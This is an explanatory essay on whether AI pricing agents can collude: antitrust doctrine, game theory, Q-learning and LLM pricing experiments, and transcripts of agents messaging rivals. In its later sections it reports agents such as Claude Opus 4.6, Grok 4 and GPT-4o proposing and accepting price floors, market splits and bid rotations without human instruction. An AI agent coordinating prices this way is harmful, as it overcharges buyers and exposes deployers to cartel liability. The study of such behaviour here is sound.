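# Can Artificial Agents Form an Agreement? Law, Intent and Responsibility

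## The question and three cases to test it on

Economists and competition lawyers call it algorithmic collusion when rival firms let computer programs set their prices and the programs end up charging roughly what a cartel would. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing programs for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's main competition regulator. Newer programs can learn a pricing strategy from experience, and some can also write to each other in plain English. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) developed to deal with businesspeople who met and made promises. It punishes rivals who agree on prices but mostly leaves alone rivals who reach the same prices separately, so liability depends largely on whether the programs, or the firms that use them, have agreed to anything.

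The underlying worry predates artificial agents. In *Algorithmic price fixing* (2026), the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who predicted in 1941 that firms able to learn from experience would eventually behave like a combination.

### Two sellers and their agents

Suppose two rival sellers, A and B, offer much the same product. Each has an agent set its prices, with the single instruction to maximise profit. Some weeks later both prices have gone up and they stay up, although nobody at A has spoken to anybody at B.

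To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each seller can charge only a low price or a high one. Profits per period are then as follows.

| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| A charges low | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 9, B earns 1 |
| A charges high | A earns 1, B earns 9 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In any single period, A earns 9 instead of 6 by choosing the low price if B's price is high, and 4 instead of 1 if B's price is low, so the low price is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two independent sellers who met only once would both choose the low price and earn 4 each. Both would prefer the 6 each that they would earn if both chose the high price. That total of 12 is the most the pair can earn, which is why a cartel would choose the high price. The high price is a *supracompetitive price*, meaning one above the level that independent competition would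 produce. A seller who undercuts a high-priced rival makes a one-time gain of 3. The usual way to deter this is a *reward-and-punishment strategy*, in which a seller keeps its price high while its rival does and cuts it for a time after the rival undercuts.

"Agent" here means software, though lawyers also use the word for a person with authority to act for someone else. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition appears in PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools where necessary and adapt to changing inputs. A *learning agent* finds its own strategy from data or trial and error instead of following a fixed pricing rule. An *LLM agent* runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, so it can write messages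 and give reasons as well as set a price. The *deployer*, such as A or B, is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and takes the gains.

The story so far leaves out how the prices went up, and the law cares about that. Three versions will serve as test cases.

In case 1, the silent case, each agent sees only the other seller's public prices, and the two never communicate. German petrol stations are a plausible real example. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research from 2024 on areas with two competing stations. Margins went up where both stations had started using pricing software, but not where a single station had. If the software merely forecast demand better, a lone adopter should have gained something too, so the pattern suggests that the two programs were responding to each other. It does not establish that they never communicated, because two stations that bought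 their software from the same vendor could produce the same margins.

In case 2, the message case, A's agent writes to B's agent proposing that both charge the high price, and B's agent accepts. Assume at first that nobody at either firm asked for the message or has read it. Something similar happened in a simulation that the testing company Andon Labs reported on in February 2026. The simulation was a run of Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model manages a vending-machine business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents, without a human plan behind the proposal, and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked." *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) gives a looser example, describing reports of AI agents recommending "a cartel" to one another on Moltbook,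 a social network for AI agents. Such talk doesn't set prices, whereas the message case requires both the exchange and the higher prices.

In case 3, the shared-service case, A and B each subscribe to the same pricing service. Its program uses information from both firms and gives each a price. Neither firm contacts the other. The best-known example is the use of the rental software RealPage by large American landlords. Such services differ, for example, in whether they pool private data and whether subscribers must charge the price the service recommends.

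The payoffs are the same in all three cases, and so is the harm to buyers.

### What the statutes prohibit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the US Congress passed in 1890, outlaws any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. It is both a criminal and a civil statute. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Under the Act, "person" includes corporations and associations, but there is no mention of software.

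Hovenkamp reads each of the three nouns (contract, combination, conspiracy) as requiring an agreement between two or more independent actors. *Agreement* here means a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. It need not be an enforceable contract, and courts never enforce price-fixing agreements.

The European rule uses broader terms. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "all agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their object or effect. Its first example is direct or indirect price fixing. Oxford University Press' *Article 101 TFEU* defines an undertaking as a legal or natural person engaged in commercial activity. Max-EuP's *Prohibition of Restrictive Agreements and Exemptions*, an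 encyclopedia entry, traces the word "agreement" in the article to the ordinary concept of a contract. In a *concerted practice*, undertakings knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. This category could matter a good deal for agents that coordinate without anything resembling an offer.

Several other terms sound alike but have different legal consequences. *Parallel conduct* is rivals doing the same thing at about the same time, for whatever reason. Two bakeries that both raise prices after the cost of flour goes up are engaged in parallel conduct, but that alone is not collusion. Under the economic test in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026), a firm acts independently if it would have done the same whatever its rivals did. The sellers in the payoff table fail that test when they keep their prices high, since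 each does so only because the other does.

*Tacit collusion* occurs when prices stay high because each seller watches and responds to the others, without any exchange of assurances. Lawyers also call it conscious parallelism, and the US Supreme Court has described it as "not in itself unlawful." A *tacit agreement*, by contrast, is an unlawful agreement that a court infers from conduct, without spoken or written terms. Sethi, whose argument depends on the distinction, admits that the terminology is awkward. Before inferring an agreement from parallel conduct, an American court looks for a *plus factor*, which is further evidence that the firms were acting together. Hovenkamp gives an exchange of price information as an example.

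### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

The law professors Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) set out the most widely used framework for this subject in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*. They sort the ways computers can help raise prices into four scenarios, and for each they ask what evidence of agreement there would be and who might be liable.

| Scenario | What happens | Evidence of agreement | Liability | Test case |
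|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree to fix prices and use programs to carry it out | Strong | Illegal per se | None of the three as stated |
| Hub and Spoke | Rivals price through the same algorithm | Mixed | Per se or rule of reason | Case 3 |
| Predictable Agent | Each firm, on its own, designs a program that reacts to rivals in a predictable way | None | Possible under other provisions | Case 1, if the deployers chose such a design |
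| Digital Eye | A learning agent finds the strategy for itself | None | Unclear | Case 1 as stated |

"Per se" illegality means that a court condemns the conduct without asking whether it did any good or harm in the particular market, a question the court does consider under the "rule of reason". The other provisions, which don't depend on an agreement, are Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which covers unfair methods of competition, and Article 102 of the European treaty, which covers abuse of a dominant position.

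Messenger is the easy scenario. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace and had agreed with other sellers to use pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices. The CMA describes a similar British case from 2016, in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry out the agreement. In both cases, people made the agreement before the software acted on it, and they would still have broken the law if the software had failed.

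The difficulty starts with Hub and Spoke. Each subscriber clearly has an agreement with the service, which lawyers call vertical because it is between a supplier and a customer. The legal question is whether there is also a horizontal agreement, between the competitors themselves. Ezrachi and Stucke would examine the algorithm's design and the firms' reasons for using it. If the algorithm's purpose is to help the users collude, the arrangement is an ordinary cartel managed by the service.

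The Predictable Agent and Digital Eye scenarios both lack an agreement, but they differ in how much the deployer had in mind. In the Predictable Agent scenario, a firm that writes "follow any increase, punish any cut" into its program knows that prices may settle above the competitive level if its rivals do the same, and that knowledge is evidence of motive. In the Digital Eye scenario, the firm gives an autonomous learner a target, such as maximum profit, and lets it experiment. Its developers may foresee tacit collusion as one of many possible outcomes, but they cannot predict when it will happen or how long it will last. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines this scenario as a gap in Article 101. A and B, who gave their agents one instruction and went back to other work, fit the Digital Eye scenario as long as the agents don't communicate with each other.

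By 2020, Ezrachi and Stucke thought they had won general agreement on Messenger and Hub and Spoke. Their 2020 paper, *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, describes the dispute as being over the other two, with several economists arguing that collusion without communication is too unstable to worry about. The consensus on Hub and Spoke has since weakened. Sethi now groups it with the tacit forms, after a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that hotels had not made an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service.

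Case 2, the message case, fits the scheme worst. Messenger is the closest category, but it begins with people who have already made a deal, and in case 2 the only offer and acceptance pass between two programs. Case 2 is close to Messenger because the agents of A and B have no rules against illegal conduct such as price fixing. Ezrachi and Stucke's autonomous learner does have such rules, and according to a footnote in the 2017 article, that scenario would resemble Messenger without them.

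Silence and a message can be hard to tell apart. In the early 1990s the US government alleged that airlines had been negotiating through their shared fare database. An airline would file a fare increase with a future first ticket date, which cost it almost nothing, then wait to see whether the others filed the same fare with the same date. These exchanges could go on for weeks. The filings were formally entries in a price list, but Ezrachi and Stucke reasonably treat them as communication. To avoid this ambiguity, suppose that the agents in case 1 post only prices at which a customer can buy immediately.

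### Three questions inside one

The question of whether algorithms can collude may mean whether the agents agree with each other, whether their deployers have agreed, or whether somebody should be held responsible for the result. These questions can have different answers, but much of the writing on the subject shifts between them.

Whether the agents agree depends on what agreement requires. If it requires only a proposal and a matching acceptance, the agents agree in the message case but not in the silent case. On a more demanding view, they must have intentions, or what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls a *joint commitment*, which the parties create together and none can cancel alone. In that case, we can tell very little from the text of the messages without knowing what kind of thing wrote them.

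Whether the deployers agreed is a separate question from whether their programs did. In discussing the Predictable Agent, Ezrachi and Stucke find that the firms "have not jointly agreed to anything" and, separately, that the computers have not agreed in the conventional sense either. In a Messenger case, the deployers have agreed and the programs only carry out the agreement. In case 2, the programs may have agreed although the deployers did not. If two sales managers had sent the same two emails, few lawyers would hesitate to find an agreement between their companies, because a company can only act through others and the law treats what its managers do in their jobs as the company's own act. This step is called *attribution*, and the dispute is over whether it works for a program. Hovenkamp points out that the Sherman Act does not specify who must do the agreeing, which seems to allow for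 agreement by programs. But Hovenkamp also holds that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do, and in case 2 they agreed to nothing.

European guidance leaves open whether two agents that don't communicate with each other have committed a violation. Lexgo's *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier* quotes the European Commission's guidelines as saying that an algorithm remains under the firm's control, so the firm is liable. But the passage starts from pricing practices that would be illegal offline. It prevents a firm from blaming its software for a violation, but doesn't establish whether there was one.

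The remaining question, who should be held responsible, can be addressed before the other two are settled, because buyers pay the high price whether or not anyone agreed to it. The OECD, in a paper on AI and competition, observes that autonomous systems blur "the line between tool and actor" and points towards tests of foreseeability and control, which ask whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. A firm could fail such a test in the silent case even if there was no agreement. In Britain, the CMA says that it may already be able to use a market investigation to remedy harmful coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any common understanding, tacit or explicit.

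## How pricing agents learn to keep prices high without communicating

In the silent case, the agents of A and B see only each other's public prices. Either could quickly gain 3 by undercutting the other, yet both prices stay high. Economists explained how this can happen long before sellers used learning software to set prices. Sellers who compete repeatedly can respond to a price cut, and the response can cost the undercutter more than the cut brought in.

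### When undercutting stops paying

In the harshest response to undercutting, each agent charges the high price until somebody undercuts, then charges the low price forever. Economists call this a *grim trigger* strategy. Whether it deters A from undercutting depends on the *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of profit in the next period.

If A keeps its price high, it earns 6 in every period. That stream is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + ..., which adds up to 6/(1 − d). If A undercuts, it earns 9 once and 4 in every later period, which is worth 9 + 4d/(1 − d). Staying high is at least as good when

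6/(1 − d) ≥ 9 + 4d/(1 − d).

Multiply both sides by (1 − d) and the condition becomes 6 ≥ 9 − 5d, so d must be at least 0.6.

Firms that change their prices frequently meet this condition easily, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997. The sellers also have to see each other's prices so that they can respond to cuts.

Reaching high prices is harder than keeping them. The calculation shows that high prices can last once both sellers follow the strategy, but low prices can last too, because if both sellers charge the low price in every period, neither can gain by changing its own price. Human cartels used meetings to move from low prices to high ones. The question is whether programs that cannot meet can make the same move by trial and error.

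### Trial and error in a table

*Q-learning* is a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the rewards and gradually favours the actions that have brought higher rewards. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. For A's agent, the situation could be the pair of prices from the last period, and the action could be its next price. If each agent can choose between two prices, there are four situations and two actions, so the table has eight entries.

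After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + d × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α determines how much a single experience changes the estimate. The last term matters most here because it makes the estimate for a price include the later consequences of charging it.

Suppose that d is 0.9 and α is 0.1, that both prices were high last period, and that A's table shows 60 for each of its two options, which is the value of earning 6 per period forever at that discount factor. A's agent happens to try the low price and earns 9. If B's agent keeps its price high and the next situation is still worth 60, the entry for undercutting becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (9 + 54), or 60.3. This is higher than the 60 for keeping the price high, so A's agent will undercut more often. If B's agent instead responds with the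 low price and keeps it there, the next situation is worth only 40, and the entry becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (9 + 36), or 58.5. Further attempts lower it towards 45. A's agent stops undercutting, even though its code contains no concept of a rival or a punishment.

B can also respond without any such concept. Once A's price is low, B earns 4 by matching it and 1 by staying high, so B's table comes to give matching the higher value. The agents return to high prices by experimenting. A Q-learning program typically picks prices at random at first and then does so less and less often, and some of those random choices will raise both prices at once. Two such programs are not guaranteed to settle on a stable pattern, because each is learning about a rival that is also changing.

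### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating. Two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market where a lower price attracts some, but not all, of the other seller's customers. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered only the last pair of prices. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations. The discount factor was 0.95, above that market's grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and counted a session as finished when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

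The outcome measure was the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the programs captured. If A and B each earn 4 at competitive prices and 6 at monopoly prices, a share of 85% means each earns 5.7. The average share was between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and amounts of experimentation tested, and 85% in the setting studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

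High profits alone don't show that the programs had learned to deter undercutting, because they might just have missed the chance to undercut. So Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. If the forced cut was small, the program that had been made to cheat also cut its price again, even though its rival's last price was still high. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the cheating program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

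Grim trigger never appeared. Programs that experiment will eventually undercut by accident, and under grim trigger one accident would leave both stuck at low prices. With the payoffs of A and B, a shorter punishment can be enough to deter undercutting. One period at the low price costs an undercutter 2d, which is always less than the gain of 3, but two periods cost 2d + 2d², which is enough once d reaches about 0.82.

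Two further checks support the interpretation that the programs deterred each other from cutting prices. The extra profits nearly vanished when the programs had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. They also shrank to 16% when the discount factor, the weight the programs gave to future profits, fell to 0.35.

The main weakness was that the programs learned slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour, or about 19 months at one change a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would wait that long, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

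### Language models need no training period

An LLM agent is already trained, so it can start pricing on the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put such agents into the market that Calvano's group had built. Two firms each had a GPT-4 agent, and each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the agent received its costs, up to 100 periods of price history, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new plans and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and it was not told that its rival was a computer.

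The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both versions told the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability." The second added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Prices were above the competitive level under both versions but clearly higher under the first. Under that version, total profits were close to those of a monopoly, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Agents given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the reminder added no new information. When the two firms used different versions, both prices were still above the competitive level, and the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival.

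A deployer would struggle to predict such effects. In a third version, the researchers told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a deterrent. The average price barely changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 in the second version), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

The agents' written plans suggest that avoiding price wars is one reason prices stay high. Of 88,419 sentences in the two main sets of runs, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from the version that produced higher prices. But a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues ran a test that would be impossible with human managers. They reset past runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price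 wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by about the same amount. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that happened in both tests and so can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. What the agent writes about price wars therefore affects its prices, though the effect is a small part of the whole increase.

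The evidence of punishment is weaker than it was for Q-learning. When a rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous period, an agent with the first version of the instructions charged about 1 cent less, and one with the second charged about a fifth of a cent less. These figures come from prices the agents chose on their own, whereas Calvano's group forced a price cut and observed the response.

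In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a more capable model that was two years newer. The agents still priced above the competitive level. Their average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and they captured about 43% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

### Unlike agents and larger markets

In these experiments, the rivals were nearly always copies of each other. Real competitors differ in their software, data and goals. Two more recent studies tested whether prices stay high despite such differences.

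*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025, updated January 2026) starts with a grim-trigger model like the one above, which predicts that one impatient seller is enough to spoil the arrangement. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, B is below the required 0.6 and will undercut, however patient A is. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices is also a problem, because it cannot reliably punish cuts. The paper then reports experiments with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, which were instructed to be patient or short-sighted. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. Prices were 10% above that level with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and 7% above it when the agents had unequal access to price data. When a patient LLM agent faced a Q-learning rival, prices were 2% above the competitive level if the rival had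 stopped learning and 8% above it if the rival was still adapting. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the result (21%), as the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Adding more sellers eventually broke the pattern. Three patient agents reached 36% above the competitive level, which was higher than two agents reached, but they took longer to get there. Four agents reached 11%, and five reached only 3%.

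The four-seller result doesn't hold for every model. Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) placed the cheapest models of four providers in four-seller markets and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives results for the last 50 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

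| Models in the market | Share of the gap to monopoly profit | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
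| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Four Claude agents priced about 44% above the competitive level, while four DeepSeek agents priced about 13% above it, close to what Keppo and colleagues found with four agents from the same provider. The GPT agents drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides, so their figure is not a sign of competition.

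Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Agents in mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the gap, against 40% in single-model markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini agents tended to end up higher, because Gemini opened at the highest price and stopped cutting its price early. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less profitable than the single-model average. The two studies are compatible, since Keppo's group mainly varied the agents' goals and information, while Lee varied only the model. The ranking of the models probably won't last, because these were budget models with their reasoning set to the minimum.

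### Are identical models responding to each other?

If A and B use the same model with the same instructions, their agents may arrive at the same price without reacting to each other, because both carry out the same calculation.

In Lee's data, every Gemini agent in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the agents settled on 3.00, far above the monopoly price that would have maximized their joint profit, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

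Identical programs can also fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 result by Hansen, Misra and Pai that identical programs with no randomness always try the same prices at the same time. In the payoff table of A and B, they would reach only the outcomes in which both prices match, worth 4 each or 6 each. They would never receive the 9 that goes to a lone undercutter, so they would choose the high price even without a threat of retaliation.

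Other evidence shows that the agents respond to each other. When one program was forced to cut its price in the 2020 study, the other reacted, which would not happen if the two had merely reasoned alike by coincidence. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), LLM agents chose how much to produce and invest, with total output determining the price. Prices ended up at competitive levels when the agents faced opponents that always played the competitive strategy or always chose the most profitable reply to recent results, but well above those levels when the agents faced each other.

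In Lee's markets, agents responded less to undercutting over time. During the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents cut their price after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. Later they did so only about one time in five. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents settled 6 cents lower and took more of the profit, and the Gemini agents mostly didn't cut their prices in response. The agents had reacted to each other while the price was settling, but afterwards there was little punishment to keep it there. A firm that dropped from the monopoly price to 1.50 while its three rivals kept their prices unchanged would have raised its profit per period from 0.20 to 0.34.

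This affects whether the result should be called collusion. For Calvano and colleagues, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, and high prices that any alert rival could exploit are a mistake. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, but it also reports Hartline's argument that some of these outcomes are better described as each firm acting non-competitively on its own. Under the test Sethi uses, an agent that opens at 3.00 whatever its rivals do is acting independently, even though its customers overpay.

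### High prices without any threat

In the cases so far, high prices have come from deterrence or from some failure to learn that undercutting is profitable. Economists long assumed that prices could stay high in no other way. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduced general readers to findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved one such result.

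In the basic model, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 1 and buys from whoever is cheaper. Competition should push the price almost to zero. Seller A uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which guarantees that over time it earns about as much as it would have by sticking to the best single price. Many standard learning programs have this property, and it looks innocent. Seller B ignores A and draws its price at random from a fixed distribution.

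Suppose B's price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This average is highest when p is 1/2, so A's algorithm learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. Half the time, B's price falls below 1/2 and B makes the sale, at an average price of 1/4, so B earns 1/8 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average in a market where the competitive price is close to zero. B can do better with a well-chosen lottery. In the researchers' calculations, the best lottery raised the average price to about 74% of the monopoly price and gave the two sellers roughly equal profits.

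B cannot be threatening A, because B's lottery never responds to anything. A's algorithm contains no plan to punish B either. It only looks for the price that does best against what B has been charging. Yet if A's algorithm meets a somewhat stricter version of the no-regret standard, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other program, so the high prices can't be explained by a seller failing to optimise. B does hold back because A would follow it down, which is not so different from fearing retaliation, but A has no such fear because B's lottery would not react to a price cut.

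The result depends on the two programs being different. The same paper proves that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common types of no-regret algorithm. An innocent-looking program can therefore lead to competitive prices or very high ones, depending on its rival. This is a problem for proposals to clear a firm by testing its algorithm alone.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

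A common objection to these findings is that the markets studied are too simple. They have a few sellers with one product each, mostly stable demand, and no new competitors attracted by the high prices. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications and that they studied only one time horizon.

Some added complications have made little difference. Random swings in demand reduced the Q-learning programs' share of the gap from 85% to 80%, or to 70% when the swings were larger. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market, which included investment decisions and firms of different sizes, prices still reached up to twice the competitive level. (Their abstract gives "up to 200% above" that level, which would be three times.) The objection is stronger for the number and variety of sellers, because prices fell quickly in some of the larger and more mixed markets.

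Field data come from real markets rather than artificial ones, but they make it harder to tell why prices rose. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. These firms may have been coordinating, or their software may have been better at finding customers who would pay more.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu's 2024 study of German petrol stations is more informative because it compares places where some stations had pricing software with places where all of them did. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only when every local competitor had adopted the software. This fits the laboratory finding that high prices usually need two programs that can adjust to each other, but it fits less well with the no-threat result, in which one learning program can be enough if its rival sets prices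 sensibly. The study does not show whether the stations' programs were punishing each other's price cuts.

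## What agents do when they can send each other messages

In the message case, A's agent writes to B's agent to propose the high price, and B's agent accepts. Researchers have put AI agents in charge of competing businesses and let them write to each other, so we can compare this case with real transcripts. Four questions help in reading them. Did an agent make an offer? Did a rival accept it? Did the messages change prices? And if one agent broke the arrangement, did another treat that as a broken deal, or only as a low price to respond to?

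### The instructions and the channels

The best-known transcripts come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how this worked in July 2026. The models wrote under human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. They could also write to their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never stepped in.

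*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* used simulated auctions and 13 models that were current in mid-2025. In each auction, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded over eight rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise its cumulative profit, and said that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. Agents could write to any buyer or seller through a chat channel, which the instructions compared to WhatsApp. The instructions did not suggest a use for the channel, and an agent could stay silent by sending an empty message.

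Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market. Three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10, set prices to maximise their own profits. In some versions they had a private back-channel, and in others they had no direct way to communicate but could all see a public board of listed prices.

Nobody told the agents in these experiments to collude, but the published descriptions mention no instruction to obey competition law. A careful deployer would add one, which limits what we can infer from the results about well-run firms. The auction write-up proposes testing such an instruction in future work, with a rule that agents must comply with antitrust law and must not coordinate prices. The existing wording may have made agents less cautious. "Do whatever it takes" is a stronger push than "maximise profit", and an agent told that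 another system checks for risk has less reason to check for itself.

### Offers and acceptances

Agents made offers in all three experiments. In the February 2026 Vending-Bench episode, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6's rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and that Opus 4.6 told one of them it was already coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 was using. According to the website Claude World, all three rivals joined.

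In Anthropic's market, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller covered which niche. Dividing a market is another standard cartel arrangement. By the third round, the agents with a back-channel had explicitly agreed on price floors.

The auction transcripts are the most detailed. Grok 4 suggested a minimum price of $25 to its "fellow sellers" and asked whether they agreed. Grok 3 Mini plainly accepted another seller's proposal, writing "Agree with S3: let's set asks at 45 USD or higher". GPT-4o arranged a rotation in which it would win the first round by asking 70 while the other seller asked 71, and then they would swap.

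It is harder to say how often this happened. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36% and o3 itself at 51%. The write-up does not give the number of games behind these percentages.

The scores also measure something broader than price fixing between rivals. Mistral Medium 3 received a 9 for repeatedly appealing to other sellers to hold a price of 48, and the explanation contains no mention of anyone accepting. In a variant where sellers could not write to each other, DeepSeek R1 received a 10 for telling a buyer, "Bid 50. I set ask 14. Trade at 32. Undercut others." That may well subvert a sealed-bid auction, but the seller was offering a customer a low price to beat its competitors, which is the opposite of what a cartel does.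 Some high scores in the main games also went to deals between one buyer and one seller. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often the sellers formed cartels, although some sellers plainly did.

### Did the messages move the prices?

Agents may exchange promises and charge high prices without the promises having caused the prices. This is a serious possibility because, in experiments where agents could not communicate, they often priced well above the competitive level. If A's and B's agents would have earned 6 each without messages, a message proposing the high price did not cause them to coordinate.

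If prices move to a figure that one agent proposed, the agents' messages may have influenced them. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the price of water rose to $3 after Opus 4.6 proposed that price. Agents acting separately could have chosen the same round number, but the proposal is the more natural explanation. It is unclear how much less customers would have paid if the models had been unable to email each other.

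The auction prices are more ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83." But each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. If a buyer bids 90, a seller who asks 80 instead of 50 raises the price from 70 to 85. Any seller who still finds a buyer gains from asking more, with or without a pact. The agents could see past trades, so some of the increase could have come from sellers learning this separately.

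Researchers can test whether messages cause the coordination by running the same market many times, switching the channel on or off at random and keeping the models, costs, demand and other instructions the same. The difference in average prices between the two sets of runs is the effect of having the channel. Suppose that A's and B's agents settle on the high price in 85 of 100 runs with messages. The messages made little difference if the agents also do so in 80 of 100 runs without them, but account for most of the coordination if they do so in only 10. The transcripts from the 85 runs could look the same in both cases, so reading more of them would not show which is true.

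Even this comparison has a weakness, because mentioning a private channel may suggest collusion to an agent. Fish and colleagues found that one added sentence about sales volume shifted prices, so the worry is realistic. A third group of runs could keep the channel but replace the rivals' messages with irrelevant ones. Researchers could also return to the point where B's agent accepted, change the acceptance to a refusal and let A's agent set its price again. Fish and colleagues did much the same with their agents' private plans.

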